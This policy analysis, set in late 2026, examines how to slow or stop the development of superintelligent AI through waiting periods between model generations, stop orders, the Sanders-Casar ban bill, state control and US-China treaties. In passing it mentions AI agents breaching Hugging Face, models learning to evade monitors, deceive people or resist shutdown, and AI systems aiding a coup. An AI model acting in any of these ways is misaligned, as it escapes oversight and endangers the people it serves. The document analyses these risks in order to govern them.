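A rule that every model must wait 90 days before helping to build its successor would limit a company to about four rounds of AI self-improvement a year at most, no matter how fast its AI worked. A 60-day wait would allow six rounds and a 14-day wait 26. The rule would therefore matter more as AI sped up research.

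A different calculation shows how far the field might advance during a pause. Researchers often measure AI progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks a model can complete. Suppose this task length doubles every four months (about 122 days) and the best models can complete 10-hour tasks when the pause begins.

| Pause | Days | Share of a doubling | Task length at the end, at the same rate |
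|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own wait | 14 | 0.11 | 10.8 hours |
| Stop order in Anthropic's draft | 45 | 0.37 | 12.9 hours |
| Proposed wait, minimum | 60 | 0.49 | 14.1 hours |
| Proposed wait, maximum | 90 | 0.74 | 16.7 hours |

This measure doesn't account for how people use the wait. A 14-day wait in which evaluators discover a hidden flaw is more useful than a 90-day wait in which nobody looks. Task length is also a poor measure of danger, because a model could acquire a dangerous skill, such as evading its monitors, without completing much longer tasks. The calculation also uses a fixed growth rate, although the reason for the wait is that AI research might accelerate that growth.

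The proposed wait may slow progress only modestly. According to Freedom Bunker, METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI might account for 80% of the increase. On those figures, if Anthropic stopped using AI in this research, progress would fall from 2 times the old rate to 1.2 times, a slowdown of about 40%. The wait would slow progress less, because it holds back only the newest model while older ones stay in use. Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

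Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks the proposed waits are too short and would still let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. A law would also have to define which models advance the frontier, or a company could divide one large improvement into several small updates to avoid the wait. The exemption for safety research is another possible loophole, because some safety work, such as teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, also makes the model more useful for building the next one.

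### What the pauses of 2026 covered and cost

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused parts of their work voluntarily. In August, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy. In September, after more trouble with its agents, it announced a much broader pause on training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

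Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei's essay presents the delay as a voluntary sacrifice to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and he said no security incident had prompted it. Some critics online suspect that Anthropic simply missed its schedule. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the October prospectus for its stock-market listing, so Amodei didn't invent the delay for his essay, but the disclosure doesn't establish why it happened.

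Anthropic has also put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. But it released two models as recently as 9 November, and neither measure stops it from selling those models or researching new ones. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." A stop order on training would probably also leave a company free to do other work unless the order covered that too.

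Investors didn't seem alarmed by the essay. The Business Times reported that Anthropic's shares were up more than 10% on the day it came out. Investors may have been reacting to other news, such as a rumoured announcement on encryption, and anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about a delay.

A longer compulsory halt could cost far more. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over about ten years, around 80% of which it can't cancel. Spread evenly, the part it can't cancel is about $114 million a day, or $5.1 billion over 45 days. The Kill Switch Act's largest fine, $20 million a day, is less than a fifth of that daily amount, so a company whose computers would otherwise sit idle might find it cheaper to disobey. A halt to one model would cost less,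 because the company could use the computers for something else.

These figures also help set the standard of proof. If a 45-day halt costs $5.1 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion, the halt is worth ordering whenever the chance of disaster exceeds about 0.5%. If the disaster would cost only $1 billion, the halt isn't worth it on financial grounds even when the disaster is certain. A sensible law would therefore accept weaker evidence for larger harms, but Anthropic's draft uses the same standard for 51 serious injuries as for human extinction.

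### Mistaken and hostile regulators

Any government with the power to stop a model might use that power badly. Ball pointed out that the administration had dismissed the new head of its AI testing centre within days of hiring him, and that the centre's other staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. With its testing centre disrupted in this way, a government could block a safe model or approve a dangerous one without realising it.

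Officials might also act out of malice. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. Wiblin dislikes the draft, but he understands why the company fears giving the president wide discretion. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei's essay discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it.

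Leaving this power out of the law wouldn't prevent abuse, however, because the government has already used export controls to stop a model, with no published standard or meaningful appeal. A narrow power with clear rules could replace that arrangement, provided the law also barred officials from using other powers to avoid those rules. Cimino wrote that Anthropic's draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place.

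A weak regulator might also give false reassurance. Thierer fears that companies would do the minimum the rules require instead of competing on safety. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who want far stricter limits, make a similar objection. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one at a time would let companies continue dangerous work with official endorsement.

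Their argument is strongest against a power that officials can use only after proving a danger. It is weaker against a waiting period, which applies whether or not a test finds anything.

### China and the smaller companies

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei says the leading US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a 90-day wait delayed every new generation by the full 90 days, a six-month lead would last two generations and a twelve-month lead four. The lead should shrink more slowly than that, because American companies would keep working with their existing models during each wait.

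The lead may also be smaller than Amodei thinks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, according to Freedom Bunker, though similar scores don't show that two models are equally useful for AI research. Amodei hopes to protect the lead with tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, so his case for slowing down depends partly on a policy that Congress hasn't yet passed.

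Le Pogam also argues that such rules favour established companies, which can afford lawyers and help write the rules. The Kill Switch Act largely avoids this by covering only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and, when sold to others, earned at least $500 million the previous year. But, like California's revenue test, it would not cover a well-funded start-up with no sales yet.

A waiting period could hurt the leading lab most, since it would have to hold back its newest model while rivals catch up. One critic accused Anthropic of wanting this because it had fallen behind.

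### Federal law and state law

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. A bill that gives the federal government a weak power to stop models could leave the country less protected if it also removes stronger state powers.

Anthropic's position on overriding state law has changed. In June it opposed doing so without a federal law at least as strong as its own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Its October draft would have replaced state rules on public risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including most of SB 53. The draft also listed a state's power to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Wiblin sees no reason for that clause except to remove the power, although nothing in the text did so because of an apparent drafting error.

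Cimino replied that the company wanted a narrow override and would clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He didn't promise that states could order a shutdown. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

The FRONTIER Act is changing in the same direction. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding duties for developers in the same three areas as Anthropic's draft. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline under which stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is stricter. That isn't obvious if, say, the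 law sets a shorter reporting deadline but covers fewer incidents. The Senate negotiators have discussed blocking some state laws in the same section that would bring in the federal courts.

The best argument for a single federal rule is that a model can't easily be confined to one state. If California halted a training run, it would delay the model for everyone. California's officials also can't see most classified intelligence about foreign rivals, and companies would have to satisfy several regulators with conflicting demands. President Trump has tried to limit state laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department team to challenge them in court, but a president can't repeal a state law by order.

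The argument for keeping state powers is that a single federal official might refuse to act. Wiblin adds that the federal government already controls the military and the intelligence services, so giving it sole control over AI companies would concentrate power dangerously. He suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same Washington court that the Commerce Secretary would use. That would keep one national standard without making every case depend on one person's willingness to bring it.

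According to thezvi, eight states suing OpenAI have already asked for a court order against further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. They also want to stop it from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure that those models share human values. Such an order would be hard to get, because a judge would have to base it on general laws not written with superintelligence in mind. If a future federal law took away state courts' power to issue such orders, the states could no longer ask for one.

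## Banning superintelligence or putting it under state control

A stop order halts one model, usually for a few weeks. A ban would make it a crime to build superintelligence, while state control would allow only a government, or companies working under its orders, to build it. People who favour either measure think supervising private developers isn't enough.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to the sponsors' announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics",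 according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to deceive people, evade a shutdown command, attack computers without authorisation, help design weapons of mass destruction, or improve itself.

HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that the bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying, owning or funding superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* lists acquiring and distributing instead of owning and funding. The difference matters most to investors, because a ban on funding would make them liable along with developers.

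Company decision-makers who broke the law recklessly (knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it) could spend up to 20 years in prison. Other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could forfeit assets and face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

The bill also pauses development of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set up rules and reviews. Developers would then submit plans before building an advanced model and get approval before deploying it. Only a new act of Congress could lift the ban itself, as Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

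A ban makes most sense if a single mistake could be irreversible. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers train AI systems without understanding what goals the systems will develop, and that humanity would get no second try with a superintelligence. Suppose a regulator approves 50 very powerful models and each approval carries a 1% chance of a fatal error. The chance of at least one such error is about 40%, which most people would find unacceptable.

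Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. He said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Some people in the industry also object to a compulsory American pause before other countries agree to one, though the bill would require the government to seek a ban by treaty.

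The bill was still in committee in November. After the midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's House sponsors, urged Democrats to make a pause their priority on the first day of the new Congress. Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", so he would almost certainly veto the bill.

### Limits that could be lifted or raised

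The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Its signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Sanders quoted both conditions in the findings of his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in March 2026, six months before he proposed a permanent ban.

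Neither condition comes with a test for whether it has been met, such as the share of scientists who must agree. Dean Ball raised a harder problem when the statement came out. He asked how anyone could prove a superintelligence safe without building one, and suspected that the answer would be a government-approved monopoly on trying to build it. Researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but the last step of proving safety would probably require exempting someone from the ban.

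In their essay of 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, rather than a ban. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to get it. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

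The most important detail is how to measure the limit. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For example, if a model gives the right tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

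OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI. Comparison is hard partly because companies split text into tokens differently. If one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 8, another that predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 150 tokens has a perplexity of 4. Measuring perplexity per character would remove this discrepancy.

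Comparing models with people is a bigger difficulty. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research found in 2022 that humans were worse at predicting the next token than even quite small language models. Measured by perplexity, AI passed people long before anyone had reason to call it superintelligent. Perplexity might still help compare one model with the next, but it can't measure how far a model is beyond human understanding.

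### Defining superintelligence in law

The ban's sponsors have already changed their definition of superintelligence once. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A court might well have decided that this included models already on sale. The version they introduced three weeks later covers only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions set a lower bar than OpenAI's leaders did in 2023, when they described superintelligence as "dramatically more capable than even AGI", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023). Trump has confused matters further by ordering officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports.

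A ban on superintelligence that carries prison terms must define precisely what it forbids. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it prohibits, as the Supreme Court did with part of a sentencing law in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The ban must also apply before the forbidden system exists, because otherwise developers might learn that a system is superintelligent only after they have built it.

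Suppose a developer trains a new model with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP by having it learn from the answers of an older, larger model. The new model beats the best human experts on 34 of 40 academic and professional tests. It designs and launches 950 of the company's 1,000 weekly experiments, while people choose all the research questions.

#### Training computation

The model falls below the bill's limit of 10^25 FLOP, so the pause wouldn't cover it. But the pause would cover training GPT-4 again, a much weaker model from 2023 that took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as estimated by the research group Epoch AI. Congress could lower the limit to 5 × 10^24 FLOP to cover the new model, but the pause would then cover even more models that pose no special danger.

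The right threshold also falls over time. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP two years from now. Computation is still the easiest of the three measures to apply in advance.

#### Test results

The model beats experts on 34 of the 40 tests, or 85%, so it exceeds human performance in "most domains" and the developer has committed a crime. Suppose the regulator then adds 40 practical tests, such as running a factory or settling a labour dispute, and the model beats experts on only five of them. It now beats experts on 39 of 80 tests, or 49%, and is legal, even though it hasn't changed and may still be superhuman at hacking and AI research.

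The choice of which human to compare the model with matters just as much. The model might beat an average adult, rather than the best expert, on 75 of the 80 tests, and so might models that millions of people already use. Tests also come late, though a regulator could require them at intervals during training. The bill's other definition, AI capable of disempowering humanity, is closer to what people fear, but nobody can safely test for that.

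#### Automation of AI research

A law could instead forbid companies from automating more than half of their AI research. Suppose a model runs 95% of a company's experiments, but employees make all the decisions about what to study. The company would break the law if the regulator counted experiments, but not if it counted decisions. Counting experiments would also catch the ordinary software that researchers have long used to test thousands of settings automatically. If the regulator counted decisions, a company could get around the law by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the model suggested.

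One big advantage of this measure is that it targets recursive self-improvement directly and applies before the resulting system exists. But it depends more than the other measures on facts that only insiders and embedded evaluators can see.

None of the three works alone. The most practical law would probably ban specific conduct, such as letting a model train its successor without human review of each major step, and use computation and tests to decide which companies to watch. The bill's list of precursor characteristics partly does this, but it bans abilities as well as conduct. Any model that can find security flaws for a bank could also attack one, so a strict reading would outlaw useful products. The new department would have to set a level for each ability, and those levels would matter more than the definition of superintelligence.

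### Forms of state control

In the mildest form of state control, companies still decide what to train, but government security staff work inside them. These staff vet employees and protect the models' weights from theft, much as the government does with contractors on secret weapons programmes.

Emergency law gives the government more power to compel companies. The Defense Production Act of 1950 was written to let presidents make companies fill government orders ahead of other customers. In 2023, President Biden also used it to make developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. But when President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress.

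Congress could also make the public a part-owner of AI companies. In June 2026 Sanders proposed a 50% public stake in the largest ones in his *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Public ownership doesn't guarantee restraint, however, because a government that profits from AI companies has a reason to want them to grow.

In a national project, the state runs the research itself or directs companies that do. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Trump's November 2025 order created the Genesis Mission, a science programme under the Energy Department, and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition", as quoted in Banyan Hill's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*. But the programme works with AI companies and doesn't take them over.

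In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed putting several states in charge of a multinational project called MAGIC. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force falls far short of any of these. In September he announced plans for an "AI Force" and a czar to lead federal AI policy, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head the force. No published order or statute appears to let it inspect a developer, stop a model or take over a project. Congress hasn't created the force, so Clayton would have to rely on powers that agencies already have, such as export controls. Those powers can be considerable, as Anthropic found in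 June, but they don't amount to a plan for state control.

### Who should hold the power?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, argued that year in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would be too important to national security to leave to start-ups. He expected the government to eventually run a project with the companies, perhaps as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He thought private companies couldn't protect their models from Chinese spies, and that a military chain of command with democratic oversight was safer than a chief executive's judgement.

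A single government project could be much more secure than several companies. If each of four companies had a 10% chance of losing its best model to spies in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 34%, compared with 5% for a single project with a 5% risk. A single project would also have no domestic rival to beat to market. OpenAI's executives rejected warnings about monitoring because the models had to ship on time, and a government project wouldn't have that particular reason to reject them.

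The Manhattan Project does little to support this argument, though. Soviet spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. The secrecy restricted people at home more effectively. In July 1945, 70 of the project's scientists signed a petition by Leo Szilard that urged President Truman to restrict the use of the bomb. It went through official channels and did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

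A worker in a secret AI project might be able to report concerns to an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress, but telling a reporter could bring charges under the Espionage Act, as it did for Edward Snowden. Outside evaluators could publish only what officials chose to declassify. Everyone who might hold the government to account would therefore have less information than they have today, even though the government itself would have more.

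Putting all the most capable AI systems in a single project would make the danger of concentrated power worse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people seizing power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace them, and no rival to the project would have comparable AI to expose or resist a coup. Altman and Brockman also reject a race with one winner and want many companies to succeed, although they have a commercial interest in that outcome.

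A national project might also replace a race between companies with a faster one between states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that rivals would see an American crash programme as a bid for dominance and would act before it succeeded. Trump gave rivals reason to think so when he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Aschenbrenner would reply that the race is already under way and that the United States should have enough of a lead to slow down when it needs to. That requires leaders willing to use the lead this way.

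Placing security staff inside several companies looks like a better first step than a single national project. The staff could make theft harder without giving one leader control of every advanced system, and outside evaluators could keep publishing. But security staff would not reduce commercial pressure. That would take rules that bind all the companies, such as a waiting period.

The objection that one country would dominate applies less to a multinational project, since no member could direct it alone. But its members would have to share secrets with governments they don't trust and agree on who could shut the project down. They would also have to stop everyone else, and one another, from building a rival.

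## What an international agreement could limit

A country that stops its own developers gains only the time that others need to catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These are rough guesses, and China's lag may have shrunk since 2025.

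An international agreement could buy more time, depending on what it limits. The table runs from the weakest option to the strongest.

| Agreement | What it could prevent | What it leaves open | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | One government mistaking an accident for an attack | Everything developers build | The US and Chinese governments |
| Shared testing practice | Dangers that one side doesn't know how to test for | What a government does after a bad result | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
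| Bans on particular uses or behaviours | For example, AI launching a nuclear weapon | Training more capable models | Scientists from both countries; the two governments, for nuclear weapons |
| Limits on the pace of self-improvement | A new model building its successor before anyone has studied it | Superintelligence, reached more slowly | Jacob Coxon |
| Caps on training computation | Very large training runs | Better methods that need less computation | Scher and colleagues, as part of a wider treaty |
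| Full halt | Superintelligence, if everyone complies | Secret work | Scher and colleagues; Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar |

### From hotlines to a slower pace

A hotline helps after something has gone wrong. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese state bank in July instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have suspected an American attack, and a call to Washington could have eased tensions. But OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public. American officials answering a call on 16 July could not have explained the breach. A hotline therefore works only if developers report incidents quickly to their own government.

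In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren also recommend regular meetings, modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They think such talks last when the scope stays narrow and both sides get something practical. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at a Beijing university, suggests starting with misuse by non-state actors, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That is probably the easiest subject to agree on, since neither government wants to help terrorists, but it leaves out what the two countries' own developers are building.

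Sharing test methods is risky, because a good test of whether a model can design a biological weapon reveals which steps are hardest. Tests also don't limit anything by themselves, since a government could learn from its rival's methods that a model is dangerous and use the model anyway.

The mildest prohibition would ban only particular uses of AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Earlier that year, scientists including Yoshua Bengio and China's Andrew Yao met in Beijing and proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers. The rule on self-improvement comes closest to restricting superintelligence. But a company could satisfy it with rubber-stamp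 approvals, as it could a limit on automated research.

A waiting period before a new model helps build its successor would work better as an international rule than as a national one. If developers in both countries waited equally long, the American lead would stay about the same instead of shrinking with every generation. Both sides would still keep advancing, and each would have to find out what the other's AI systems were doing inside private laboratories.

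### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed on the weakest option and are discussing the next two. In September 2026, shortly before Xi visited the White House, American officials led by Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the countries held an AI dialogue even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

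In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that superintelligence "may be too super", and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". This was a change of tone for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win. But according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody has said what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

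The official accounts of the two summits differ. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) gives the September wording, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the November summit.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting again by November | The two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" |
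| Commitments, September | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Preventing "misuse and abuse" together; keeping AI under human control |
| Safety, November | Trump: "joint guardrails" | Xi: both countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" against safety risks |
| Military use, November | Bessent: a human must take part in military decisions | Xi: AI should always remain under human control |

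Xinhua attributes the November sentence on AI to Xi alone and presents it as something the countries ought to do. It reports no agreement on AI and no remark by Trump about AI. Governments often leave unfinished business out of such statements, so the omission doesn't prove that Trump invented the guardrails. But other governments and companies have only his word for them.

The military understanding is just as loose. Bessent announced it on CNBC, and VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The second version would allow an AI system to order a minor strike by itself. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council,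 a think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure might follow an AI system's recommendation unless the rules define which decisions humans must make.

Erica Lonergan, a scholar of international security, classifies the September agreements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce misunderstanding between rivals. Arms control, by contrast, limits what a state may have or do. The dialogue and the channel wouldn't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and neither includes verification or enforcement. Lonergan still sees a use for them because both countries worry that AI in military systems could cause accidental escalation.

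Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, said the Shenzhen summit served Xi's aim of "dragging things out", according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). A new American rule that further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the presidents met.

### Why both governments resist slowing down

The American argument is mostly about China. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). After Shenzhen, he said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. At the news conference where he announced joint guardrails, Trump also repeated that whoever wins superintelligence wins (Global Times, 2026, *Trump speaks highly of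 China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*). He considers the technology "almost completely good" and opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

China's stated reasons concern development and equal treatment. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes "technological monopolies". AI is also central to Beijing's current five-year plan, which Lonergan quotes as urging China to "seize the commanding heights" in technology. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the new American chip rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese economist Cui Fan thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Beijing would have little reason to sign an agreement that preserved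 that advantage.

Bessent's argument is a good reason not to slow down alone, but a weaker reason to reject a limit that binds both countries, since neither would get ahead if both obeyed. Trump's slogan is harder to answer because a leader who expects to win may not want the race to stop.

Suppose a government values winning at +100, losing at −100, a mutual halt at 0 and human extinction at −1,000, and thinks it has a 70% chance of winning if nobody dies. If q is the chance that the race ends in extinction, the expected value of racing is

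(1 − q) × (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100) − 1,000q = 40 − 1,040q

Racing then looks better than a halt only if q is below about 4%. The values are arbitrary, and a government might count extinction as far worse than ten lost races. But the example shows that the leading country's interest in a halt depends heavily on how dangerous its officials think superintelligence is. A country with a 30% chance of winning would prefer the halt even if it saw no danger.

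The United Nations has done little to change these calculations. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but both cover only non-military AI and neither can bind a state. The following month, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, governments have not agreed on any. The United States and China can each veto a binding resolution in the Security Council.

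### A draft treaty for a full halt

The strongest option is to stop progress toward superintelligence. The most detailed proposal for this is a draft by Scher and colleagues, who work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under their proposal, the halt could last for decades, but people could keep using the AI they already have.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test an AI for this capability, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised work beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. Officials would therefore only have to prove that somebody had exceeded a limit.

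#### Who would be in charge

The treaty would be open to every state. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could add others and would decide by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would maintain the rules and coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept the rules without signing, as it already does with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

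This arrangement reflects who has power over AI, but it makes the treaty fragile. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval for every medium-sized training run in the coalition. During a quarrel over trade, either country could stop the other from training a new medical model. The Technical Body could reduce this risk by presuming approval for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but each council member could veto that too.

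#### Caps on computation

The draft treaty sets separate limits for new models and for further training of models that existed when it took effect. The last column shows how long 16 Nvidia H100s, which are common AI chips, would need to reach each limit. Scher and colleagues calculated the times for the 10^22 and 10^24 limits, and the other time is based on the same computing speed.

| Limit | Rule above it | Time on 16 H100s |
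|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and may use only approved techniques | About 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of an older model | About 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on training a new model | About 2 years |

The 10^24 FLOP limit is a tenth of the one in the Sanders-Casar bill. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and better methods would shrink any safety margin.

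#### Chips

Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility. States would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them. The Technical Body would track every new AI chip from the factory onwards, and the council could limit annual production to prevent members from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement.

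The limit of 16 chips enforces the cap on new models well, since an illegal project would have to keep running for two years to exceed that cap, but it enforces the cap on older models badly. Someone could download a powerful model published before the treaty and give it the forbidden amount of further training in 73 days, on chips that nobody had to register. The drafters mention lowering the limit to eight chips, which would double the time to 146 days.

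#### Research

The draft also restricts research, because AI progress doesn't come from computation alone. The restrictions cover work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. The Technical Body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

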